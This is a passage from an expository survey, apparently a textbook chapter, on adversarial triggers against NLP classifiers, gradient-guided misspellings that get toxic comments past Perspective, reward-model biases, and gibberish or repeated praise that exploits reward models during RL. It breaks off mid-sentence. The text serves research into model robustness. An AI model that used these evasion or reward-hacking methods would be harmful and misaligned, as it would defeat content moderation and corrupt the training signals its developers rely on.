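HotFlip looks for a separate edit to each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one trigger that would work on all of them. With $t$ for the trigger, $x$ for a text, $f$ for the classifier and $\tilde{y}$ for the verdict they wanted, they minimised the average loss on that verdict:

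$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big]$$

For sentiment, the search starts by putting the trigger "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews. It averages the gradient of the loss over the batch and uses the HotFlip estimate to list the 20 most promising replacements for one word in the trigger. It then runs the classifier with each candidate, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and moves to the next word. It repeats this on new batches until the trigger stops changing.

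Wallace and colleagues ran this search on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They excluded words in a sentiment dictionary, because otherwise the search could have returned "amazing" to make negative reviews look positive. The search chose three words to attack a network that reads words in both directions, and four characters to attack a network that used ELMo, a pretrained model that builds word vectors from characters and context.

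| Model | Reviews attacked | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | positive | "zoning tapping fiennes" | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Word vectors | negative | "comedy comedy blutarsky" | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| ELMo | positive | "u^{b" | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| ELMo | negative | "m&s~" | 90.1% | 52.2% |

Longer triggers did more damage. In the attack on positive reviews, one word lowered accuracy to 46% and ten words lowered it to 13%.

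The paper reports transfer between models for other tasks but gives no transfer figures for sentiment. The clearest case is SNLI, a data set in which a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues searched for single words using the averaged gradients of two models, then tested the words on a third model not used in the search. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence lowered the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%.

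### Triggers and counts in the training data

Models trained on the same data may share a weakness because they learned it from the same word counts. To test this, Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI by pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label. A word has high PMI with a label when texts containing the word carry that label more often than texts in general. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, and the other nine triggers listed for that label were all above the 97th percentile.

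They also ran the test in reverse, using the counts to pick the words most associated with contradiction and putting each in front of the second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, this lowered one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". "No" arguably changes the meaning of the sentence, so the model may partly be right to change its answer. "Tv" gives no such reason to change the answer, so its effect is better evidence that the model had learned the skew in the data.

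Wallace and colleagues conclude that simple word associations cannot fully account for the triggers that gradient search found in a reading-comprehension task. Triggers built from words that often appear next to the right kind of answer forced the attacker's chosen answer on 0% to 29% of questions, depending on the question type. Triggers found by gradient search did so on 32% to 48%.

The PMI test was not run on sentiment, so it is unknown why "zoning tapping fiennes" works. The words may have appeared in a few negative reviews by chance, or they may have been so rare in the training data that the network's response to them is close to arbitrary. The search also excluded words in a sentiment dictionary, which limits what the trigger can reveal because the classifier probably relies on those words most.

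A trigger made of unrelated words is also easy to filter out. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later paper with a similar title, makes this objection, searches for sensible-looking triggers, and uses them to retrain the classifier. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already reported successful triggers that seemed natural to human readers. Natural wording makes the attack more practical, but it doesn't show how often the trigger appears in real text.

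### Deleting words until almost nothing is left

Instead of adding words to change a verdict, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words while keeping the verdict the same. They defined the importance of word $x_i$ as the fall in the model's probability for its original answer $y$ when that word disappears:

$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

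To save time, the program estimates each word's importance as $e_{x_i}^\top \nabla f$, which is the HotFlip estimate for replacing the word's vector with zeros. It removes one of the least important words, recalculates, and repeats for as long as the model's answer stays the same.

On SNLI, an average of 1.5 words remained after reduction. In one example, the first sentence described a couple dancing in the street, and the second read "Two man is dancing on the street". The model classified the pair as a contradiction with a confidence of 0.98. Reducing the second sentence to "dancing" left the label unchanged and lowered the confidence to 0.71. In a reading-comprehension example, reducing the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did" raised confidence in the correct answer from 0.78 to 0.91. Feng and colleagues say that sentiment analysis gave similar results, but they report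 no figures for it.

Human readers did much worse on the reduced texts. On SNLI, their accuracy fell most for pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, from 76% to 28%. It fell from 76% to 61% for contradictions and from 55% to 53% for neutral pairs. The remaining words still carried some information, because guessing without reading them would give three accuracies that sum to 100%, and these sum to about 140%.

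Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence rather than skewed data. Nobody trains these models to be unsure about fragments, so their confidence can stay high when a text stops making sense. To address this, they trained the model further on the reduced texts, rewarding equal probabilities across the labels. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs did not change, but the average reduced text grew only from 1.5 to 2.2 words.

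The surviving word may not be the one that decided the original verdict. The program tries many deletions and keeps those that preserve the answer, and a word's importance changes as others are deleted. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word after one deletion and the least important after the next.

### A network that imitates the search

These searches need the model's gradients, which a service like Perspective does not provide. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) instead attacked a substitute, a toxicity classifier they had trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments, changing one character at a time until the substitute gave each a toxicity probability below 0.15.

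Each step in these attacks became a training example for a second network, the attacker. Given the sentence before the change, the attacker learned to predict the position and new character that HotFlip had chosen. After training, it could propose changes to new sentences without calculating gradients.

The best version needed an average of 5.1 changes to get a toxic comment past the substitute, compared with about 4.5 for two standard HotFlip searches and 56 for random changes. It was 19 times faster than one of those searches and 39 times faster than the other. Without the roughly 15% of comments that mostly repeat profanities, the average was 1.9 changes.

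Gil and colleagues then used the attacker on 136 toxic comments and sent the results to Perspective. Five changes per comment lowered the average score from 0.90 to 0.67. "This article sucks" fell from 0.93 to 0.22 when "sucks" became "xuxks", and "to be driven away and die" fell from 0.82 to 0.32 when "die" became "dke". The verdict changed from toxic (above 0.7) to uncertain or non-toxic (below 0.3) for 42% of the comments. Gil and colleagues count all of these as misclassified but don't report how many scored below 0.3, and a site might still send an uncertain comment to a moderator.

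Annotators still judged 87.6% of attacked comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered toxic ones. The attacked comments came from a different version of the attacker, but that version made more changes per comment against the substitute, so the result probably holds for the milder attack too.

Gil and colleagues did not try random misspellings on Perspective, so the 42% doesn't show how much the gradients helped. The attack shows that a weakness found in one classifier carried over to another that its developers had kept private. Like the earlier misspellings, the attack mostly hides the insult, so it reveals little about how the classifier treats words it recognizes.

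### The largest effect and the most errors

A search for the word most likely to flip a verdict doesn't account for how often each word occurs. Suppose a rare surname would flip the verdict on 60% of reviews but appears in only one in 100,000. It would cause fewer than one error per 100,000 reviews. A common word that appears in one review in 50 and flips the verdict on 5% of those would cause 100 errors, but the search would still return the surname.

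The search also tests the classifier on text unlike anything in its training data. No ordinary review starts with "comedy comedy blutarsky", so training did little to determine how the network responds to it. A trigger shows that an attacker can control the verdict and that the network doesn't reliably use the whole sentence as a reader would. To show that the classifier uses a word in ordinary text, researchers have to remove the word from real texts without changing the correct label and check whether the score changes.

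### Separating correlation from reliance

*UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, uses a language model to propose surface patterns automatically. Its program shows the model small batches of training texts with the labels hidden, and the model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. On Civil Comments, this produced 1,695 proposals, and 223 remained after the program repaired faulty code and merged duplicates.

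A pattern must then be associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The program screens the ten best patterns by testing them on the classifier. For a pattern linked to toxicity, it checks whether the classifier labels harmless comments containing the pattern as toxic more often than comments without it.

For the final test, one language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern, and another checks that the correct label is still the same. The classifier scores both versions, and the program calculates the change in probability for the associated label $y$:

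$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{rewritten}}) - p(y \mid x)$$

The classifier is judged to rely on a pattern if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

On MNLI, another data set for the same task as SNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Four of them show how the odds ratio in the data can differ from the result for the model:

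| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Rewritten texts | p-value, BERT | p-value, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half the words shared | follows | 3.2 | 188 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradicts | 5.4 | 78 | 0.003 | 0.91 |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

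Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row as their example of a strong correlation that the models ignore. This evidence is weak because only 27 texts were available. By the paper's estimate, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. The average fall was 7.4 points, more than the 6.8 points for the pattern in the row above, on which BERT relied. That row is more convincing because both networks scored the same 78 rewritten texts, and only BERT's answers changed reliably.

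On Civil Comments, both networks relied on all ten patterns. Removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 67 points on average, although the rewrites were meant to keep the label. Removing group names and related terms lowered it by 43 to 52 points, and removing frequent uses of "you" lowered it by 40. Removing exclamations had the smallest effect, at 24 points, and this effect was no longer significant when the program removed only the exclamations.

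The identity terms would have been easy to miss with word counts alone, because the ten single words with the highest PMI were all insults. To compare the two lists, Ravuru and Srivastava used each to form balanced groups of comments and retrained only BERT's final layer on them. BERT's accuracy in its worst subgroup rose from 59.0% to 64.8% with the insult list and to 71.8% with the patterns from *UNMASK*. The improvement came with a 1.6-point drop in average accuracy.

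By contrast, BERT relied on none of the 13 sentiment patterns, which were all groups of words such as "superb" and "excellent". Replacing those words with other expressions of the same opinion changed the probability by less than one point on average. One of the two data sets was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the words "zoning tapping fiennes" had cut another network's accuracy to 29%. The models differ, so the results can't be compared directly, but they are compatible, because a classifier can handle the usual ways of praising a film and still misclassify reviews when odd words are added.

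*UNMASK* would probably never have tested that trigger, because it only tests patterns that a language model proposes and that appear in at least five texts. It also misses shortcuts that can't be written as a simple rule, such as a topic or a style. Gradient search doesn't depend on guesses, so it remains useful for finding candidates to test on ordinary text.

### Training on edited pairs

The main remedy is to change the training data so that irrelevant words no longer predict the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people edit texts just enough to change the correct label and trained models on both the original and edited texts, as described in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*.

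This can work because the edits balance how often an unchanged word appears with each label. Suppose that 80 positive and 20 negative reviews contain the word "comedy". An editor writes a version of each review with the opposite sentiment but keeps "comedy". The originals and edited versions together contain the word in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. If the labels are also balanced overall, a classifier that sums word weights gives "comedy" a weight of zero. Words that editors had to change, such as "delightful", keep their association with the label.

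On SNLI, editors revised either the first or the second sentence of a pair. The table gives a model's accuracy after training on different data.

| Training pairs | Ordinary test pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 ordinary | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 ordinary and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

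On test pairs whose first sentence had been edited, training on edited pairs raised accuracy by 20 points over training on the same number of unedited pairs. It also beat training on 60 times as many unedited pairs, though not on test pairs whose second sentence had been edited. On unedited test pairs, it lowered accuracy by four points compared with training on the same number of unedited pairs. Some of the gain may also come from training on the same style of edit that the test used.

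A further experiment gives more direct evidence that the shortcut became weaker. A network given only the second sentence of each pair, which is not enough to do the task properly, still scored 69% on the ordinary test. After training on the original and edited pairs together, it scored only 44%. Editing the first sentence changes the pair's label but leaves the second sentence the same, so the second sentence no longer predicts the label by itself.

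How well the remedy works depends on which edits people make. If they mostly replace one adjective with its opposite, a model can learn that adjectives decide the label and still fail on negation or sarcasm. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, criticise small edits as too simple. They used a language model to make larger changes. The resulting text was more varied, and in some settings training on it improved sentiment classifiers more than training on hand-edited reviews did. Ravuru and Srivastava kept their own rewrites out of the training data, partly because Joshi and He (2022) had found that the benefit of training on edited text depends on the kind of edit.

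For toxicity, an editor could turn an abusive comment about gay people into a harmless one that still reads like a comment. Jigsaw's balancing text came from encyclopedia articles, so it did not supply such examples. Edited pairs would protect less against triggers found by gradient search, because they balance only the words in the edited texts, and the search can use any word in the vocabulary.

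## Scoring every token with a reward model

When the input is short enough, a researcher can score every possible input and sort the results instead of using a gradient search. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten reward models, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer to a single question. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

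### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually build a reward model by modifying an existing language model to output a single numerical score for a prompt and an answer. The first section's formula for fitting these scores to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It converts $d$, the first answer's score minus the second's, into the probability $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ that a person prefers the first answer.

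As with a classifier, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct outcome, which here is the answer the person chose. If both answers have the same score, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores in the right direction about seven times as strongly as when it scores 2 points higher.

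Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that adding a constant to every score under one prompt doesn't change the loss, so scores under different prompts need not share a scale. Scores from different reward models are also hard to compare. In the 2025 experiment, the average token score was −30.4 with one model and 16.6 with another.

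### One question, every token

Christian and colleagues used nine of the top twenty models on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and its highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Of these ten, four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. The question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's has about 128,000. At an assumed 1,000 answers per second, scoring all of Gemma's one-token answers would take just over four minutes. Scoring its roughly 66 billion two-token answers would take about two years. There are about 10⁵⁴ ten-token answers, which is too many to score.

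The table shows some of the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for two models that one developer had trained on the same preference data.

| | Built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22), "Wonder" (4.19), "HOPE" (4.16) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20), "imagination" (2.84), "Opportunity" (2.64) |
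| Among the lowest | "raping" (−9.63), "Hitler" (−9.56), "murderers" (−9.50), "massacres" (−9.31), "blacks" (−9.25) | ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists" (−11.06), ".startswith" (−11.00), "homosexual" (−10.93) |

A writer coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The other top answers are ones many people would give, and the models ranked them above more than 100,000 alternatives. This makes it unlikely that reward models have learned only accidental word associations.

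The two models' lowest-scoring tokens differ. Christian and colleagues see the influence of harmlessness training in the words for violence on the Gemma model's list, and of helpfulness training in the fragments of code on the Llama model's list. Both lists also contain names for minority groups. The Gemma model gave "pathologist" exactly the same score as "blacks", so some of the order at the bottom may be arbitrary.

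One-word answers are also unlike the text that reward models normally score, which is often several paragraphs long. The question asks for one word, so "love" is a plausible answer, but no chatbot would reply ".assertFalse", and raters have probably never compared such a reply with anything. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the Gemma model's scores for "love" and "blacks" imply that a person would choose "love" with odds of about 800,000 to 1. No set of human comparisons could support such a figure, so it must be an extrapolation.

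### "Best", "worst" and common words

In all ten models, a few tokens scored far above the mean and none scored equally far below it. In the Gemma model from the table, "love" is 6.9 standard deviations above the mean and "blacks" is 2.8 below. In the Llama model, "freedom" is 6.3 above and "homosexuals" is 2.8 below. This asymmetry suits reinforcement learning, which pushes a language model towards the highest-scoring answers. It is less suited to avoiding harm, which requires a model to distinguish bad answers from terrible ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that developers may contribute to the problem by asking raters which answer is better and never which is worse.

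They then compared the scores with two lists of words that experts had rated by sentiment. Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as they should for this question. In eight of the ten models, the scores also rose more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones.

When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever instead of the best, negative words scored higher, with "cancer", "war" and "genocide" among the words that gained most. These reward models therefore use the question, whereas a sentiment classifier that adds up word weights would give "war" the same weight after either one. But they don't treat "worst" as the exact opposite of "best". Some tokens scored well as answers to both questions, including "sonder", "Depends" and "Impossible", and others scored badly on both, including code, profanities and the names of groups.

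Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, which is odd, since the frequency of a word has little to do with whether it is a good answer. Christian and colleagues regressed the scores on the logarithm of word frequency and found a significant positive slope in most models:

| Question | Models with a significant preference for common words | The same, after accounting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
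| "best thing ever" | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| "greatest thing ever" | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| "worst thing ever" | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, which explains much of the effect for the "best" question. This difference can't explain the effect for the "worst" question, where negative words should score higher. Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the underlying language models, which learned in pretraining to give common words a higher probability.

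### A comparison with human rankings

The human judgments used for comparison with the scores came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 people had made 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items. The reward models scored each item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

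Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. τ averaged 0.29 between the models and the visitors, which means they agreed on about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. It averaged 0.55 between two models, or agreement on about 78% of pairs. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another.

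| Item | Rank by visitors | Average rank by models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Black people | about 202 | 6,591 |

Agreement was lowest for the items that visitors liked least. They ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models placed it considerably higher.

The visitors are a weak standard for human values. They chose to take part, they saw pictures, and "Which do you rank higher?" is a looser question than the one the models answered. Someone may rank the universe above love because it is bigger. These differences could explain much of the disagreement about technology or gravity, but they less convincingly explain a gap of more than 6,000 places for "Black people".

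### Why group names score low

A low score for a group's name can be correct. No group of people is a sensible answer to "the greatest thing ever", and if the question is about the worst thing ever, a good reward model should give "Jews" a very low score. It is unclear why these names scored below thousands of other words that make equally little sense as an answer. Many people avoid the words "Blacks" and "homosexuals", and hostile writers favour them, so their low scores are weaker evidence of bias than the low rank of "Black people".

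Christian and colleagues suggest that group names occur disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. They compare this with the way toxicity classifiers learned to flag "gay" from comments in which it mostly appeared as an insult. But a reward model learns from pairs, which makes the condition stricter. Suppose that a model simply adds up a weight $w$ for each word, and that $c(y)$ is the number of times a word occurs in answer $y$. With $y^+$ as the preferred answer, $y^-$ as the rejected one and $d$ as the gap between their scores, each training step changes the word's weight in proportion to

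$$\Delta w \propto \big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\,\big(c(y^+) - c(y^-)\big)$$

If a word occurs equally often in the preferred and rejected answers, training neither raises nor lowers its weight, however offensive the conversation. The weight falls only if the word occurs more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred answers to the same prompts.

That could easily happen. If a prompt asks for a joke about Muslims, the rejected answer may tell one, while the preferred answer declines without naming anyone. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited a widely used set of such comparisons from Anthropic. For the "harmless" portion, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two replies. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in that portion's prompts than in the prompts of the "helpful" portion.

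The audit also examined about 4,200 preferred answers from the harmless portion. Only 11.8% were safety refusals or explanations of the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or asking what the user meant, and such replies presumably seldom name a group. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. Those answers may contain group names as often as the rejected ones do, which would weaken the effect. Counting group names in the prompts can't settle the question, because both answers share the same prompt.

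Some evidence suggests that the low scores arise during preference training. Christian and colleagues also ranked tokens by the probability that Gemma language models assigned to them as answers. When they combined the rankings for "best" and "worst", the bottom of the list contained odd fragments of text but no taboo words or insults, which the reward models had ranked at the bottom.

Other evidence fits the explanation less well. In the small Gemma reward model, most of the twenty tokens with the lowest combined scores for "best" and "worst" were group names. They included "Jews", "Africans" and "Asians", but also "Germans" and "Whites". Several other models gave very low scores to "Democrats" and "Republicans". Rejected answers may mention all of these groups, but the model may instead have learned a broader rule, which many raters would endorse, against naming any group of people when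 asked what is best or worst.

One could test the explanation by counting how often each name appears in preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts, and checking whether the difference predicts its score. A stronger test would be to train two reward models that differ only in whether their data includes the comparisons with group names. Chehbouni and colleagues prepared such data by removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of Jigsaw's 50 identity terms, but they used it to train language models without a separate reward model. A third test would use questions to which a group's name is the correct answer, such as "Who celebrates Passover?" If "Jews" still scored badly, the model would be penalising the word itself.

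### When the group is in the prompt

A chatbot rarely answers with just the name of a group, but users often mention their own group. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a test that puts "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of otherwise identical answers. Demir and colleagues report that such statements change which answer a reward model scores higher. The test isolates the effect of the words, but chatbot answers don't normally begin that way.

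Demir and colleagues changed the group in the prompt instead, writing pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. A reward model from Skywork, a developer with several models on the RewardBench list, scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

This difference alone needn't affect a chatbot. If the reward model adds the same bonus to every answer under the "white" prompt, their ranking stays the same, and training methods that compare only answers to the same prompt cancel the bonus out. But the difference was larger for answers that a language model had written for the "white" and "male" prompts. The bonus therefore depends on the answer, and training on such scores can teach a chatbot to answer the two prompts differently.

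### Love, freedom and the base model

The small Gemma and Llama reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, yet one ranked "love" first and the other "freedom". In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced this difference to the language models the developer had started from.

The study used a psychological word list that separates agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "skills") from communion (relationships, as in "love" or "friends"). It also increased the number of questions to 54, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For negative questions, the pattern reversed. Among each model's ten highest-scoring tokens,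 the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that the original Gemma and Llama language models gave to these words, even before any instruction tuning. To look for the largest differences without a word list, Christian and colleagues compared the probability $p$ of each token under Gemma with its probability $q$ under Llama:

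$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The difference in log probability can serve as a reward score because it describes the reward that would turn one model into the other. The factor in front of it keeps very rare tokens from dominating. For example, if a junk token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, and that of "Freedom" rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the difference is 6.9 for the junk token and 2.3 for "Freedom". After weighting, "Freedom" scores 0.63 and the junk token almost zero. On the real models, "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting mark, "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

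Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 comparisons from a different source removed most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after that many comparisons.

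The developer of the "love" and "freedom" pair used more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained. Its training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve the base model's associations, so the contrast between the two models may be larger than usual.

This finding complicates the search for shortcuts in reward models. A toxicity classifier's weight for "gay" can be traced to counts in its labelled comments, but a reward model's high score for "freedom" may come from text that no rater saw, in which case auditing the preference data would not reveal the source.

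### Longer answers and gibberish

For answers of more than one token, the 2025 experiment used gradient search, which swaps tokens one at a time to raise or lower the score. With the small Gemma model, the search found "LOVE" in asterisks, which chat interfaces display as bold type. It scored 9.05, compared with 4.56 for the bare word. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies odds of about 90 to 1 that a person would choose the bold version over the bare word. For longer answers, the search produced ungrammatical but recognisably warm text about authentic love and beautiful imperfections. The lowest-scoring answers were mostly code, sometimes with "Jews" added, whether the question was about the greatest thing or the worst.

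A search that starts from readable text and makes small swaps may never reach the strangest inputs. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched more widely by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. A language model outputs numbers, each standing for a token. Zhang and colleagues converted these numbers to text with the wrong token list, which turned fluent sentences into nonsense, and the reward model scored the nonsense. In one version they used a different model's list, and in the other they shuffled the list once at the start.

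They trained on 10,000 real user prompts and tested on 100 others, with eight answers to each. For comparison, they also scored one GPT-5 answer per prompt and strings of random tokens. One of their two targets, the Llama-based one, ranked first on RewardBench 2, the leaderboard's successor.

| Answers | Mean score, Llama-based | Share above GPT-5, Llama-based | Mean score, Qwen-based | Share above GPT-5, Qwen-based |
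|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Trained nonsense, another model's token list | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Trained nonsense, shuffled token list | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the Llama-based model gave a score of 43.8 to a string that repeated "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule". GPT-5's story scored 30.6. The results for random tokens show that the reward models don't generally give gibberish high scores. With the shuffled list, the nonsense also scored badly before training, averaging −18.2.

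The scores don't seem to come from individual words. Zhang and colleagues cut the answers from the first version to various lengths and scored them. Their average score stayed below GPT-5's up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048. A sum of fixed word weights would not produce a jump like that from repetitive text. The attacking model was rewarded only for complete answers, which may be why the shortened ones scored so poorly.

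Code fragments were among the lowest-scoring one-token answers in 2025 but appeared in the highest-scoring long answers in 2026. The experiments used different reward models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a token's score on its own doesn't reliably predict its effect in a long answer. Zhang and colleagues also turned off the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model, and ordinary chatbot training has no counterpart to their scrambled token lists. A chatbot that starts from fluent English is therefore unlikely to come across these strings, and more likely to find slight changes to normal text that earn smaller rewards, such as bold type.

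## Training a language model to please a sentiment classifier

A language model that starts out writing fluent English can end up writing strange text if its reward is a classifier's score. Several of the clearest examples come from sentiment classifiers. The policy (the language model in training) continues a text, such as the first words of a film review, and reinforcement learning raises the score that a sentiment classifier gives the result. The classifier doesn't change during training, so the policy can keep exploiting any error the classifier makes.

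### The objective and its optimum

Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the original model generates text $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability that the policy generates it, and $r(x)$ its reward. The simplest objective is the expected reward, $\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy under this objective generates only the text with the highest reward, or texts if several tie. If the highest reward is 5, any probability on a text with a reward of 4.9 lowers the expected reward. This is mode collapse, which the paper calls distribution collapse.

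Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the policy and the original model are identical. It grows as the policy puts more probability on texts that the original model would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset a given increase in divergence.

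To find the best policy, put both terms into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, gives

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

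The first term of $J$ is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the original model with each text's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

In an invented example, the original model writes ordinary text with probability 0.999 and a string of repeated praise with probability 0.001. The ordinary text gets a reward of 0, and the repeated praise gets a reward of 5.

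| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{5/\beta}$ for the praise | Share of outputs that are praise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

As $\beta$ approaches 0, the share approaches 100%. Most of the change happens between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so a developer who sets the penalty slightly too low can get a very different model.

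The scale of the reward matters too. If $\beta = 1$ and the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a text is positive, the optimal policy is equivalent to sampling from the original model and discarding each text with the classifier's probability that it is negative. A text rated 99.97% positive then gets about twice the weight of one rated 50%. If the reward is the log-odds instead, the first text gets about 3,000 times the weight of the second, so the policy gains much more from pushing scores to an extreme.

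### The same gibberish for every prompt

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a sentiment classifier's log-odds as the reward. The researchers, at OpenAI, were developing a way to train language models on human comparisons and needed a known reward to test it on. They trained the classifier on Amazon product reviews and used it to score the 24-token continuations that GPT-2, an early language model, wrote for book excerpts.

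The paper includes samples from a policy trained without a KL penalty. The three openings concern a woman's love for a man, a remark about someone's clothes, and a passenger who may have missed a plane that exploded. The policy continued each opening twice, and all six continuations were "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average reward was 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

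Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictable output. The continuations now differed slightly from each other, and some included names such as Liam or Chloe. But they were still gibberish, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly", and their average score was the same. Splitting the KL divergence into two parts helps to explain this:

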